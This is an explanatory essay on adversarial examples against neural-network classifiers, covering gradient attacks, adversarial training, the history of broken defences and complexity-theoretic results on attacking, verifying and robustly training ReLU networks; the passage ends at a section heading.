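# Does computational hardness explain why defences against adversarial examples keep failing?

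## What adversarial examples are, and what has to be explained

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly, within an agreed limit, so that a classifier gets it wrong. For example, an attacker takes a photograph that a neural network labels correctly and shifts its pixel values by amounts too small to see. The network then gives it a different label, often with high confidence. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues coined the term in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). They found such a change for every sample they tried, on every network they studied. One figure shows quite different pictures that the image classifier AlexNet labelled as an ostrich after each was altered imperceptibly. A fairly large share of the altered images also fooled other networks, trained separately with different settings or on different data.

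Researchers have proposed defences ever since, and others have kept breaking them. The reason may be computational. Making a classifier robust may be a harder problem than attacking it, or robust classifiers may exist that no efficient algorithm can learn. Other possible explanations are a shortage of training data, poor testing of the defences, and ground rules that favour the attacker. Comparing these explanations requires some definitions and a little complexity theory.

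### Definitions

Treat an input x as a list of n numbers, such as pixel brightnesses on a scale from 0 to 1, and write f(x) for the label that the classifier f gives it. The perturbation ball of radius ε around x is the set of inputs within distance ε of it:

B(x, ε) = { x′ : ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε }

The norm ‖·‖ determines how distance is measured. A common choice for images is the ℓ∞ norm, the largest change to any single coordinate. With ε = 8/255, a standard setting, an attacker may change every pixel at once by up to 8 of the 255 brightness steps. The ℓ2 norm is ordinary Euclidean distance. The norm and the radius ε are part of the threat model, which specifies what the attacker knows, may change and wants to achieve. Much of the literature assumes a white-box attacker, who knows the network's architecture, its weights and any defence used with it.

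If y is the true label of x, an adversarial example is any x′ in B(x, ε) with f(x′) ≠ y. The classifier is locally robust at x if f(x′) = f(x) for every x′ in B(x, ε). Local robustness alone is cheap, since a classifier that labels every picture "cat" has it everywhere. Marro and Lombardi (2023), in *Computational Asymmetries in Robust Classification*, define adversarial examples by comparison with f(x) as well, which makes no difference wherever the classifier gets the unaltered input right. Defence papers usually report robust accuracy, the share of N test inputs that the classifier labels correctly throughout the ball:

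robust accuracy = (1/N) · |{ i : f(x′) = yᵢ for every x′ in B(xᵢ, ε) }|

Nobody can compute robust accuracy by checking every image in the ball. A colour image of 32 × 32 pixels has 3,072 values, and at ε = 8/255 each can take up to 17 settings, which gives about 10³⁷⁸⁰ images. Researchers therefore run an attack and report the share of inputs that the classifier still labels correctly. Unlike an exact attack, which finds an adversarial example whenever one exists, the heuristic attacks in everyday use may miss it. The measured figure is therefore only an upper bound on the true robust accuracy, as Croce, Gowal and colleagues (2022) point out in *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses*. If a better attack later lowers a published figure, the original paper overestimated its defence's robustness.

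### A linear classifier

Changes that are individually trivial can together flip a classifier's answer. Take a classifier of 28 × 28 greyscale images, which have n = 784 pixels. It computes a score w·x + b and answers "seven" if the score is positive and "three" if it is negative. Suppose that every weight in w is either +0.1 or −0.1, and that a greyish picture of a seven scores +1. The attacker lowers each pixel with a positive weight by 0.02 and raises each pixel with a negative weight by 0.02. Each change lowers the score by 0.1 × 0.02 = 0.002, so together they lower it by 784 × 0.002 = 1.568. The score falls to −0.568 and the answer becomes "three", although no pixel has changed by more than about 5 of the 255 brightness steps. Random changes of the same size would mostly cancel, typically shifting the score by only about √784 × 0.002 = 0.056.

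In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) gave the general form. If an input has n coordinates and the weights have average magnitude m, an attacker who changes each coordinate by at most ε can shift the score by εmn, which grows with n even though ε stays fixed. They tested the attack on a logistic regression model that distinguished handwritten 3s from 7s. At ε = 0.25, which visibly alters the images but leaves the digits readable, the model's error rate rose from 1.6% to 99%.

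They also proposed that near-linearity makes deep networks vulnerable too, because these networks behave almost linearly near a typical input. That claim has held up less well. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports that an input and its adversarial counterpart lie on different linear pieces of the network, and that the network is markedly less linear in the direction of the attack than in a random direction. But deep networks, like linear models, can be fooled by adversarial changes much smaller than the random noise they tolerate. Szegedy and colleagues fooled a small digit-recognition network on every image with changes of average size 0.063, but the network still classified about half of the images correctly after they added random noise of size 1, which made the digits hard for a person to read.

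### Gradient attacks and adversarial training

Training a network means adjusting its parameters θ to lower a loss L(θ, x, y), a number that is large when the network's output for x is far from the label y. A gradient attack holds θ fixed and adjusts the input to raise the same loss. The gradient ∇ₓL lists how fast the loss rises as each pixel rises, and the backpropagation algorithm that serves for training also computes it cheaply. The fast gradient sign method of Goodfellow and colleagues takes one step, x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL), which on a linear classifier is exactly the attack worked out above. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps of size α:

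xₜ₊₁ = Proj( xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓL(θ, xₜ, y)) )

Proj moves any point that has left the ball back to the nearest point inside it. The attacker usually starts from a random point in the ball and may restart from others. PGD is heuristic, because the loss can have many local maxima and the steps may end on a poor one. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, investigated this by restarting PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images. They found maxima that lay far apart but had very similar loss values, and conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better, though they conceded that isolated higher maxima could exist. The plain loss may be the wrong function to maximise against an unusual defence, and an attacker who knows the defence will write a new one. This is an adaptive attack, and Tramèr,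 Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, consider choosing that loss the key step.

Adversarial training turns the attack into a training method. In place of the average loss on the data, it minimises the average of the worst loss in each perturbation ball:

min over θ of E₍ₓ,ᵧ₎ [ max over x′ in B(x, ε) of L(θ, x′, y) ]

The inner maximum is an attack on the current network, and the outer minimum is ordinary training. In practice, each training step draws a batch of images, runs an attack such as PGD on each, and updates θ on the attacked images with their correct labels. Goodfellow and colleagues had done this with their one-step attack in 2014, and the network's error rate on examples from that attack fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. Mądry and colleagues used PGD and reported robust accuracy above 89% on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and 46%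 on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. A classifier whose worst-case loss is near zero has no adversarial examples inside the ball. But PGD gives only a lower bound on the inner maximum, so a low training loss does not prove that the worst-case loss is near zero.

### Kinds of defence

Adversarial training is a training-time defence, meant to produce a robust model that is fixed before any input arrives. An inference-time defence does extra work on each input, for example by "purifying" an image to remove a possible perturbation before a fixed network classifies it, or by readjusting the network for that input. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) lists detectors as another common approach. A detector is meant to recognise and reject adversarial examples rather than label them correctly. Some of the detectors studied in *Adversarial Examples Are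 Not Easily Detected* (Carlini and Wagner, 2017) add an extra class, "adversarial", to the network's list of labels; others train a second network to sort natural images from altered ones, or apply statistical tests. Once trained, a detector of this sort is as fixed as the classifier, and an attacker can treat the two as a single network to fool.

A certified defence comes with a proof of local robustness for given inputs. No attack within the stated ball can succeed on those inputs, so it doesn't matter how hard the evaluators searched for one.

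### "There is" and "for all"

Complexity theory classifies yes-or-no problems by how the time needed to solve them grows with the size of the input. An algorithm counts as efficient if that time stays below some fixed power of the size ("polynomial time"). The class NP contains problems of the form "is there an x with property R?", where x is short and an efficient algorithm can check R. The standard example is satisfiability, the problem of deciding whether a formula's variables can be set to true or false so that the whole formula is true. With n variables there are 2ⁿ possible assignments, but checking any one is quick. The class coNP contains problems of the form "does every x have property R?". A single counterexample proves that the answer is "no", but nobody knows a way to give short proofs of "yes" in general. The class Σ₂ᴾ contains problems of the form "is there an x such that for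 all y, R holds of x and y?", where even checking a proposed x can be a coNP problem.

Marro and Lombardi put the tasks of attacker and defender in these terms:

| Task | Question | Form |
|---|---|---|
| Attack | Is there an x′ in B(x, ε) with f(x′) ≠ f(x)? | NP |
| Check of local robustness | Is f(x′) = f(x) for all x′ in B(x, ε)? | coNP |
| Robust training | Are there parameters θ such that, for all x′ in B(x, ε), f_θ(x′) = f_θ(x)? | Σ₂ᴾ |

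The form of a question only sets an upper limit on how hard it can be. To show that a problem is as hard as any in its class, one has to prove that every other problem in the class translates into it, which Marro and Lombardi do for robust training. Most complexity theorists believe, though no one has proved, that NP-hard problems have no efficient algorithm and that Σ₂ᴾ-hard problems would have none even if NP problems could be solved in a single step.

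Theorems of this kind prove worst-case hardness, which means that some instances are hard. Satisfiability is NP-hard, yet software solves many very large formulas from industry every day. Average-case hardness is stronger, because it requires typical instances drawn from a stated distribution to be hard. Marro and Lombardi choose networks that encode logical formulas for their proofs, and don't consider how likely ordinary training is to produce such networks. They acknowledge this, and add that average-case proofs remain very difficult to obtain outside a few special settings.

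### The record

In 2017 Carlini and Wagner evaded all ten detection schemes they examined, which came from seven papers. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, took nine defences accepted at that year's ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, and circumvented six completely and one partially. In 2020 Tramèr and colleagues circumvented all thirteen defences in their study. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, ran a standard set of four attacks on more than 50 models from 35 papers. They measured lower robust accuracy than published for all but two models, and for all but one when they used a version of the attacks that needed slightly more computation. For 13 models the drop exceeded 10%. In 2022 Croce and colleagues tested nine inference-time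 defences, and all nine fell short of their published figures. By March 2025 Carlini, Rando and their co-authors had counted more than thirty peer-reviewed defences that later analysis had shown to be ineffective. In May 2026 *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* still described a persistent cycle in which defences are proposed and then broken.

These counts do not give a failure rate. The search behind *AutoAdvExBench* found 1,652 papers possibly about defences, most of which nobody has publicly attacked. Tramèr and colleagues broke all thirteen defences they studied, but they had chosen them to illustrate different ideas, not at random. Some defences have also withstood attack. Athalye and colleagues attacked the adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues and found nothing to invalidate the original claims, and *Laundering AI Authority* still lists adversarial training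 and certified defences among those that withstand adaptive attacks. It adds that adversarial training scales poorly and reduces accuracy on ordinary inputs, and that certificates typically cover only very small perturbations.

Defences in this record count as failures either because their robustness is poor, even if accurately reported, or because it is much lower than claimed. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255, Mądry and colleagues reported a robust accuracy of 46%, and Athalye and colleagues measured 47%. The claim was sound, but the robustness was poor, given that undefended networks of the time classified about 95% of unaltered images correctly. On the same dataset and at the same radius, one purification defence had a published robust accuracy of 51.02%, but Croce and colleagues measured 3.7%, so it had almost none of the robustness claimed for it.

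### Four possibilities

Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn (2018), in *Adversarial examples from computational constraints*, set out four mutually exclusive reasons why all known classification algorithms might be vulnerable:

1. No robust classifier exists.
2. Finding a robust classifier takes too much training data.
3. Limited data contain enough information to find one, but the computation is intractable.
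4. Nobody has found the right algorithm yet.

The four headings exclude one another only for a fixed task and a fixed ball. Digits at a small radius might fall under a different heading from photographs at a large one. Bubeck and colleagues argued for computational intractability by constructing an artificial task on which robust learning is possible in principle, but which a broad class of efficient algorithms cannot learn robustly. The conference version, by Bubeck, Lee and colleagues (2019), added a second task whose hardness rests on a cryptographic assumption. Their hardness is average-case, because the learner receives random samples from a distribution, whereas Marro and Lombardi's theorem concerns the hardness of finding parameters for a given network at a single input. The search for explanations has continued, and *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations*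 (2026) cites the work of Bubeck and colleagues as one of five attempts to explain adversarial examples.

Intractability and a missing algorithm are hard to tell apart, since both predict a long run of disappointing defences. A working robust classifier would rule out intractability for its task, and a hardness proof for realistic data would rule out a better algorithm, but another broken defence is weak evidence either way. The four possibilities also leave out bad measurement. They are possible reasons why robust classifiers are missing, but they don't explain why a paper would report 51% when the true figure was below 4%.

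A satisfactory explanation has to apply to networks that arise in practice. A theorem about a purpose-built network or an artificial distribution shows that hardness can occur, but it still has to be connected to what ordinary training produces on photographs. The explanation must also account for the attackers' success. Attackers too have to search an enormous ball, and Szegedy and colleagues called finding the closest adversarial example a hard problem. An argument that made everything hard would imply that attacks fail as often as defences. Athalye and colleagues note that an attacker needs only one way through, whereas a defender has to show that no attack can succeed. This difference is important, but it applies equally to the defences that survived, so it cannot explain on its own why adversarial training stayed at 46% while others fell to nearly zero. Finally, the explanation has to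 deal separately with low robustness and overestimated robustness. If robust training is intractable, 46% is about what one might expect after years of competent effort. When a published 51% shrinks to 3.7%, the question is instead why the first evaluation missed so many adversarial examples that a later one found.

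## How hard it is to attack a network, or to check that it is robust

Many neural networks consist of layers of rectified linear units, or ReLUs. A ReLU computes a weighted sum z of the values in the previous layer and outputs max(0, z). It is active if z is positive and inactive otherwise. For a fixed set of active units, the whole network is a linear function, and standard software can quickly search for an adversarial example by solving one linear program for each wrong label. But the set of active units changes with the input, and n units allow up to 2ⁿ combinations. No known algorithm solves the full problem quickly in the worst case. Finding an adversarial example for a ReLU network is NP-complete, which means that it is among the hardest problems in NP. Proving that no adversarial example exists is coNP-complete.

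### Reluplex

*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) proves that a more general problem is NP-complete: deciding whether a ReLU network has an input that meets given linear constraints and produces an output that meets others. The proof translates 3SAT into this problem. 3SAT is the problem of deciding whether a formula's variables can be set so that all its clauses are true at once, where each clause joins three variables or negated variables with "or". Small groups of ReLUs compute the negations and the clauses, and a last unit adds up the results. With k clauses, the sum reaches k only if every clause is true, so an input that produces the output k gives a satisfying assignment.

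Network inputs are real numbers, however, while the variables of a formula are either true or false. The proof therefore needs a constraint that keeps each input x within a small δ of 0 or 1. The expression in the paper's appendix, max(0, δ − x) + max(0, x − 1 + δ), doesn't do this, because it equals 0 at x = ½ and so doesn't exclude that value. An easy fix is to require that x − max(0, 2x − 1), which is the distance from x to the nearer of 0 and 1, be at most δ.

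The paper's main contribution is Reluplex, an algorithm that often does much better than trying all 2ⁿ combinations. It extends the simplex method for linear programs. It temporarily allows a ReLU's output not to match its input, repairs the mismatch, and splits the problem into an active and an inactive case only if the same unit needs repeated repairs. Katz and colleagues tested it on 45 networks from ACAS Xu, a prototype collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Each network has five inputs and 300 ReLUs, so there are up to 2³⁰⁰, or about 10⁹⁰, combinations. Splitting on about 10% of the units was often enough to settle the others.

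The proofs were still slow. One safety property took an average of 2.7 hours on each of 41 networks, and Reluplex ran out of time on four more. The researchers also checked local robustness at five inputs. At one of them, the time needed to prove robustness rose steeply with the radius of the perturbation ball:

| Radius (ℓ∞) | Time for the proof |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | 6 seconds |
| 0.025 | 221 seconds |
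| 0.05 | 1,331 seconds |
| 0.075 | 4,344 seconds |
| 0.1 | 14,560 seconds (about 4 hours) |

A larger ball leaves more units free to switch between active and inactive, so there are more cases to rule out. At another input, Reluplex found adversarial examples at the three largest radii in 24 to 239 seconds, but took 609 seconds to prove there were none at a radius of 0.025. A search can stop at the first adversarial example, but a proof has to cover the whole ball.

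### Turning a formula into a classifier

An attacker's question is narrower than the one in *Reluplex*: does any point in a perturbation ball have a different label from the centre? Marro and Lombardi proved that this special case is NP-complete too. It is in NP because an adversarial example is its own proof. Anyone can measure its distance from the original input and run the network on both. (The proof assumes that inputs have a fixed finite precision, as image files do.)

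To show that the problem is as hard as any in NP, they turn an arbitrary 3SAT formula with n variables into a classifier with the labels 0 and 1. The input under attack is c = (½, …, ½) and the radius is ½ in the ℓ∞ norm, so the perturbation ball is the cube of all points with coordinates between 0 and 1. The classifier works as follows:

1. It rounds each coordinate to a bit, which is 1 if the coordinate is above ½ and 0 otherwise.
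2. It evaluates the formula on these bits.
3. It outputs label 1 if the formula is true and the input is not exactly c. Otherwise it outputs label 0.

Rounding requires a sudden jump, and a ReLU network can only produce slopes. But because inputs have finite precision, there is a smallest gap μ between different values, and the network can fit a steep slope into that gap:

step₀(z) = (ReLU(z) − ReLU(z − μ)) / μ

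step₁(z) = (ReLU(z + μ) − ReLU(z)) / μ

On the values that can occur, step₀ is 1 if z is above 0 and step₁ is 1 if z is at least 0; otherwise they are 0. The rest follows from these two functions:

bit(xᵢ) = step₀(xᵢ − ½)

not(a) = 1 − a

and(a, b) = step₁(a + b − 2)

or(a, b) = step₁(a + b − 1)

The paper's appendix misprints the last one as step₁(a + b), which would give 1 even when a and b are both 0.

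The centre c has label 0 whatever the formula is. Any assignment that satisfies the formula is a corner of the cube with label 1, so it is an adversarial example. Conversely, any point of the cube with label 1 rounds to a satisfying assignment. An adversarial example therefore exists exactly when the formula is satisfiable. Building the network takes little time, so a fast exact attack that worked on every ReLU network would also solve 3SAT quickly, and with it every other problem in NP.

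Take the formula (x₁ ∨ x₂) ∧ (¬x₁ ∨ x₂), where ∨ means "or", ∧ means "and" and ¬ means "not". (Repeating a variable pads each clause to three entries.) The input under attack is (½, ½), with label 0. At the point (0, 1), the left clause gives or(0, 1) = step₁(0) = 1 and the right clause gives or(1, 1) = step₁(1) = 1. Both clauses hold, so (0, 1) has label 1 and is an adversarial example. Now add the clause ¬x₂. The original two clauses can hold together only if x₂ is true, so the longer formula has no solution:

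| Bits after rounding | x₁ ∨ x₂ | ¬x₁ ∨ x₂ | Label | Label after adding ¬x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1, 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

With the extra clause, the network outputs 0 on the whole square, so it is locally robust at the centre. Checking this took four rows of a truth table. With 100 variables the table has 2¹⁰⁰ rows, about 10³⁰, and every known method for deciding whether a formula has a solution takes exponential time in the worst case. Proving local robustness amounts to proving that a formula has no solution, which is why the problem is coNP-complete.

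The theorem also covers other norms and attacks that aim for a particular wrong label. The proof only requires the ball to contain a point that rounds to each possible assignment, so it works for a Euclidean ball of radius ½ even though that ball doesn't reach the corners of the cube.

Attacking a network and verifying its robustness are equally hard for an algorithm that must always be right. An exact attack that finds no adversarial example has proved that the network is locally robust, and an exact check that returns "not robust" has proved that an adversarial example exists. The two tasks differ only in the evidence they produce, since a proof of robustness may be enormous.

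The constructed classifier is also very different from a trained one. In the example above, the point (½, ½ + μ) rounds to (0, 1), so an adversarial example lies right next to the centre. With n variables, 2ⁿ regions meet there, and the hard part is finding one with label 1. The network's output is constant inside each region, so the gradient doesn't show which way to move. Attacks such as PGD work on ordinary networks because following the gradient of the loss usually leads to a wrong label.

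### Approximating the distance

One can also ask how far away the nearest adversarial example is. Computing this distance exactly is at least as hard as deciding whether an adversarial example exists within a fixed radius, because the distance answers that question for every radius. But a rough answer might be good enough. If the nearest adversarial example lies at distance r₀, and a program proves robustness out to a smaller radius r, then r₀/r is the factor by which the program underestimates the distance.

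Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks*, proved that even approximating the distance to the nearest adversarial example is hard in the worst case. Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can certify a radius within a factor of about ln n of the true distance for every network with n neurons. The theorem describes what happens as n grows, but as an illustration, ln 10,000 is about 9.2, so a fast program that never certifies too large a radius would certify one about nine times too small on some networks. Under the stronger assumption that 3SAT needs exponential time, they also rule out algorithms somewhat slower than polynomial time.

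Their result is for the ℓ1 norm, which adds up the sizes of the changes to all the coordinates, not the ℓ∞ norm that most image benchmarks use. It also does not rule out a program that is accurate on nearly all networks but does badly on a few.

### What exact verifiers can handle

Verifiers have improved a great deal since Reluplex. The strongest now use bound propagation, which calculates, layer by layer, a lower and an upper limit on what each unit can output anywhere in the ball. If the lower limit on the correct label's score is above the upper limit on every other label's score, the network is locally robust. When the limits are too loose to decide, the verifier splits the problem, for instance into the cases where one ReLU is active or inactive, and calculates tighter limits for each part. This is fast when a few splits are enough, but the number of parts can still grow exponentially.

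An annual competition tests these programs. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, report on seven verifiers and 25 sets of problems. The winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 2,575 problems in the main track, proving the property in 1,493 and finding a counterexample in 1,082. The problems include checks on controllers and databases as well as the robustness of image classifiers. They still include the ACAS Xu networks, now with a time limit of 116 seconds per property. Run times on these properties originally ranged from seconds to days.

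The image classifiers in the main track include residual networks with 2.5 to 3.8 million parameters, which sort small photographs into 100 or 200 classes. A verifier has 100 seconds per image. The α,β-CROWN team proposed these problems and left out images that plain bound propagation can already verify, so the remaining images are harder than average. But the networks were trained using bound propagation, which makes them easier to verify than most networks.

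The number of parameters is a poor guide to how hard a verification problem is. A secondary track includes VGG-16, an image network with 138 million parameters, but some of its problems let the attacker change only one pixel. The same track includes vision transformers with only about 70,000 parameters. Their designers limited them to two or three layers so that verifiers might be able to handle them. These transformers classify only about 60% of unaltered CIFAR-10 images correctly, and the attacker may change each pixel by at most 1/255, an eighth of the usual limit.

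Some of the problems are designed to catch errors in the verifiers. One set encodes 100 random 3SAT formulas, with up to 100 variables, as ReLU networks, much as in the proofs above. The designer knows which formulas have solutions, so a wrong verdict exposes a bug. Another set contains counterexamples deliberately placed where they are hard for PGD and similar attacks to find. Under the stricter of two scoring rules, Kaulen and colleagues counted 62 incorrect or unsupported answers in the main track. Of these, 55 came from SobolBox, a tool that relies on sampling and doesn't guarantee its "robust" verdicts, and none came from α,β-CROWN. They also found counterexamples that worked on one computer but not on another because the computers rounded differently, so even a program that is exact in theory can give wrong answers in floating-point arithmetic.

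### How close heuristic attacks come

Marro and Lombardi compared heuristic attacks with an exact attack on the same images to find out how much the heuristics miss on trained networks. They used 2,241 images from MNIST and 2,269 from CIFAR-10, and published the resulting adversarial examples as a dataset called UG100. For each dataset, they trained each of three small architectures in three ways: normally, adversarially with PGD, and adversarially with changes that make the network easier for a solver to handle. The 18 networks had about 2,000 to 80,000 parameters.

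On each image they ran seven heuristic methods, including PGD, the fast gradient sign method and simple random noise, and kept the nearest adversarial example found. They then ran MIPVerify, an exact attack that represents the state of each ReLU as a yes-or-no variable and passes the problem to an optimisation program. If it finishes, MIPVerify finds the nearest adversarial example that exists.

With its stronger settings, the pool overestimated the distance to the nearest adversarial example by 4.09% on MNIST and 2.21% on CIFAR-10, averaged over the networks. Faster settings gave 4.65% and 2.04% and took about eight hours on a single desktop computer, while the experiment with the stronger settings and the exact solver used about 45,000 core-hours on a cluster. A straight line fitted to the pool's distances explained about 99% or more of the variation in the true distances (average R² between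 0.990 and 0.998), so one could correct most of the overestimate.

Errors of this size would hardly change measured robust accuracy. The pool wrongly counts an image as robust only if the true distance is within ε but the distance it finds is not. At ε = 8/255, an error of 4% is about a third of a brightness step, so it would affect only images whose nearest adversarial example lies just inside the edge of the ball.

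Some results were weaker than the averages. On one adversarially trained MNIST network, the faster pool overestimated distances by 9.5%, and R² fell to 0.977. PGD alone, with its stronger settings, overestimated distances on MNIST by an average of 11%. In most comparisons, the pool did worse on an adversarially trained network than on a normally trained one with the same architecture, so attacks may lose some accuracy as networks become more robust.

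There are also reasons to doubt that these results carry over to the defences that researchers publish:

- **The networks are tiny.** Exact solving was feasible only at this size, and it cost accuracy. The CIFAR-10 networks classified between 32% and 56% of unaltered images correctly, against about 95% for ordinary networks of the late 2010s.
- **The hardest cases are missing.** MIPVerify had up to two hours for its main run on an image. Where it didn't establish the exact distance, Marro and Lombardi dropped the image from the comparison, which removed 12% of cases on MNIST and 16% on CIFAR-10 on average. On one normally trained CIFAR-10 network with just 11,330 parameters, it finished only 56% of them. Heuristic attacks may do worse on the cases that defeat the solver, and this experiment can't tell.
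- **None of the networks was built to mislead an attack.** Adversarial training leaves the gradients usable. A defence that makes them useless could hide adversarial examples from PGD even on a very small network.

The experiment therefore supports only the claim that, on small networks with usable gradients, a varied set of attacks usually finds an adversarial example almost as close to the original input as the nearest one.

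### Why attacks succeed despite the theorems

NP-completeness concerns the attacker's problem, so it would protect networks if it mattered much in practice. But published attacks have broken one defence after another with heuristic methods, and in UG100 the pool found an adversarial example at some distance for every image. An attacker needs only a point in the ball that the network mislabels, not the nearest adversarial example or an algorithm that works on every conceivable network. So far, training has produced networks with many such points and with gradients that lead to them, rather than networks that behave like hard logical formulas.

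The computational burden falls on whoever wants to prove that a network is robust. Failed attacks, however many, don't prove it, and exact verification takes too much computation for most large networks at the usual perturbation radii. Certified training avoids this problem by producing networks that simple bounds can verify, but other defences are usually tested only with attacks. Their published robust accuracy is therefore an upper bound on the true value, and computational hardness helps explain why nobody has replaced it with an exact figure.

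Computational hardness does not explain why some of those bounds were so far off. Croce and colleagues used heuristic attacks, not an exact solver, to show that a purification defence had almost none of its claimed robustness. The attacks found adversarial examples with far less computation than a proof would need, and the original evaluation had missed those examples for avoidable reasons.

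## Why robust training is harder than attack in the worst case, and whether that explains the failures

An attacker takes a network as given, while a defender who trains one must choose parameters that withstand every input in the perturbation ball. Marro and Lombardi proved that the defender's problem is harder in the worst case. Attack is NP-complete, whereas finding robust parameters is complete for Σ₂ᴾ, the class of "there is ... for all" problems. They see this gap as a reason attackers keep breaking new defences. Their theorem is correct apart from a misprint, but the inference from it to the broken defences is much less secure.

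### The theorem

An instance of the problem consists of an input x, a radius ε, a ReLU network f_θ whose parameters θ are still open, and a quick test v that determines which parameter settings count as valid. The question is whether some valid setting makes the network locally robust at x:

Is there a θ such that v(θ) = 1 and, for every x′ in B(x, ε), f_θ(x′) = f_θ(x)?

Theorem 3.7 of the paper states that this problem is Σ₂ᴾ-complete for the ℓ∞ norm, and a corollary covers other norms. The problem is hard even though it requires robustness at only one input, which the network need not label correctly.

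The printed theorem has "if v(θ) = 1, then" where it should have "v(θ) = 1 and". Under the printed wording, any invalid θ would be a solution, because an "if ... then" statement is true whenever its first half is false. A single invalid θ would make the answer "yes", so the problem would be trivial. The proof in the appendix uses "and", as did Marro's statement of the problem in his earlier thesis, *Asymmetries in Adversarial Settings* (2022).

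The problem belongs to Σ₂ᴾ because checking a proposed θ takes only a quick run of v and a check of local robustness at x, which is a coNP problem. This requires θ to fit in a reasonable number of bits, as the weights of any network stored on a computer do. The longer part of the proof shows that the problem is as hard as any in the class.

### Turning a quantified formula into a training problem

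The hardness proof starts from a 3SAT formula R(θ, y) with two groups of variables, θ and y. The problem is to decide whether some choice of θ makes R false for every y. This can be seen as a game in which the defender sets θ, then the attacker sees θ, sets y, and wins if R is true. A θ that makes R false for every y guarantees the defender a win. A 1976 result of Stockmeyer's implies that deciding whether such a θ exists is Σ₂ᴾ-complete.

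Marro and Lombardi translate the game into a network much like the one they built for the attack problem, with the same centre c and the same cube as the perturbation ball. In this network, only the y variables come from rounding the input. The bits of θ are network parameters, and the test v accepts only 0 or 1 for each. The network outputs label 1 if R(θ, y) is true and the input is not c, and label 0 otherwise.

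The construction fixes all the other weights. The centre c has label 0 for every θ, so an adversarial example is a point of the cube whose bits make R true. The network is locally robust at c exactly when no y makes R(θ, y) true, so a robust θ exists exactly when the defender can win the game. A fast algorithm for finding robust parameters would therefore solve every problem in Σ₂ᴾ quickly.

With one bit on each side, the input is a single number between 0 and 1, and the attack starts at ½:

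| Formula R | Parameter θ | Label below ½ (y = 0) | Label above ½ (y = 1) | Robust at ½? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| θ ∧ y | 0 | 0 | 0 | Yes |
| θ ∧ y | 1 | 0 | 1 | No |
| θ ∨ y | 0 | 0 | 1 | No |
| θ ∨ y | 1 | 1 | 1 | No |

For θ ∧ y, the defender can choose θ = 0, which makes the label 0 everywhere. For θ ∨ y, no setting is robust. If θ = 0, the attacker can change the label by moving the input above ½. If θ = 1, a move in either direction changes the label, because only the point ½ itself has label 0.

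A parameter in this construction is little more than an extra input that the defender sets first. The network computes θ ∨ y as step₁(θ + y − 1), so θ is added to the sum like the bias of an ordinary unit.

The proof needs θ to be a bit, as the formula (θ ∨ y) ∧ (¬θ ∨ ¬y) shows. The formula is true whenever θ and y differ, so the attacker can always win by choosing the opposite of θ. But if the defender could set θ = ½, then θ and ¬θ, which the network computes as 1 − θ, would both equal ½, which is too small to make either clause true on its own. The left clause would fail at y = 0 and the right clause at y = 1, so the network would be robust even though neither θ = 0 nor θ = 1 wins the game for the defender.

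Wurm (2026), in *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems*, found the same loophole in a proof about backdoors, which are hidden triggers that force a network to give a particular label. He describes using the loophole as abstaining on a variable. In the proof here, the test v rules this out. The proof would also work for other values of θ if the network rounded θ as it rounds its inputs, but it would fail if the defender could change the other weights.

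### What an instant attack would be worth

Suppose the defender had an exact attack that ran instantly. Testing any proposed θ would then take no time, but with m parameter bits there are 2ᵐ settings to test, or about 10¹⁵ for m = 50.

The defender doesn't have to test every setting θ separately, because an adversarial example y found against one setting also rules out every other θ for which R(θ, y) is true. The defender can collect adversarial examples and propose only settings that withstand all of them. Adversarial training works in a similar way.

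Yet no training scheme that repeatedly calls an exact attack can be fast on every instance unless the polynomial hierarchy collapses. The hierarchy is a series of classes that begins with NP and Σ₂ᴾ and continues with longer alternations of "there is" and "for all". If a polynomial number of calls to an exact attack always sufficed to find robust parameters, every problem in the hierarchy could be solved with a polynomial number of NP questions, which most complexity theorists consider very unlikely. Wurm uses the same argument to show that repeatedly checking local robustness is not a complete method of scanning for backdoors.

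### From the theorem to the broken defences

Marro and Lombardi argue that two features of their proof carry over to practice, though they don't claim that real training problems look like their construction. The first is that neural networks can learn mappings as complicated as Boolean formulas, with many local optima. The second is that a defender has to rule out every bad input, whereas an attacker needs to find only one. This requirement is part of the definition of robustness, so no realistic change to the setting removes it. If anything, the theorem seems to understate the defender's burden, since a real defender needs a network that is both accurate and robust on many inputs.

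Marro and Lombardi support the argument with an analogy from logic. Satisfiability is NP-complete, but software routinely solves very large formulas. Deciding formulas that begin with "there is ... for all" is Σ₂ᴾ-complete, and they say such formulas are much harder to solve in practice. If attacking a network is like solving an ordinary formula, and training a robust one is like solving a quantified formula, then attackers would usually succeed despite NP-completeness, and defenders would usually fail. Better attacks would not solve the defenders' problem, because they would still have to search over the network's parameters even if attacks were instant.

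The argument fits the record of failed defences well. Marro and Lombardi point to defensive distillation, in which one network learns to imitate the softened outputs of another, and to detectors, purifiers and ensembles of weak defences, all of which attackers have broken. The argument also explains why attacks succeed, which it could not do if it implied that attacks were hard too.

But its explanation of that success relies on the analogy, not the theorem. The paper gives no measurements or references for the claim that quantified formulas are harder in practice, and it presents the extension to neural networks as a conjecture.

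### A constant network is always robust

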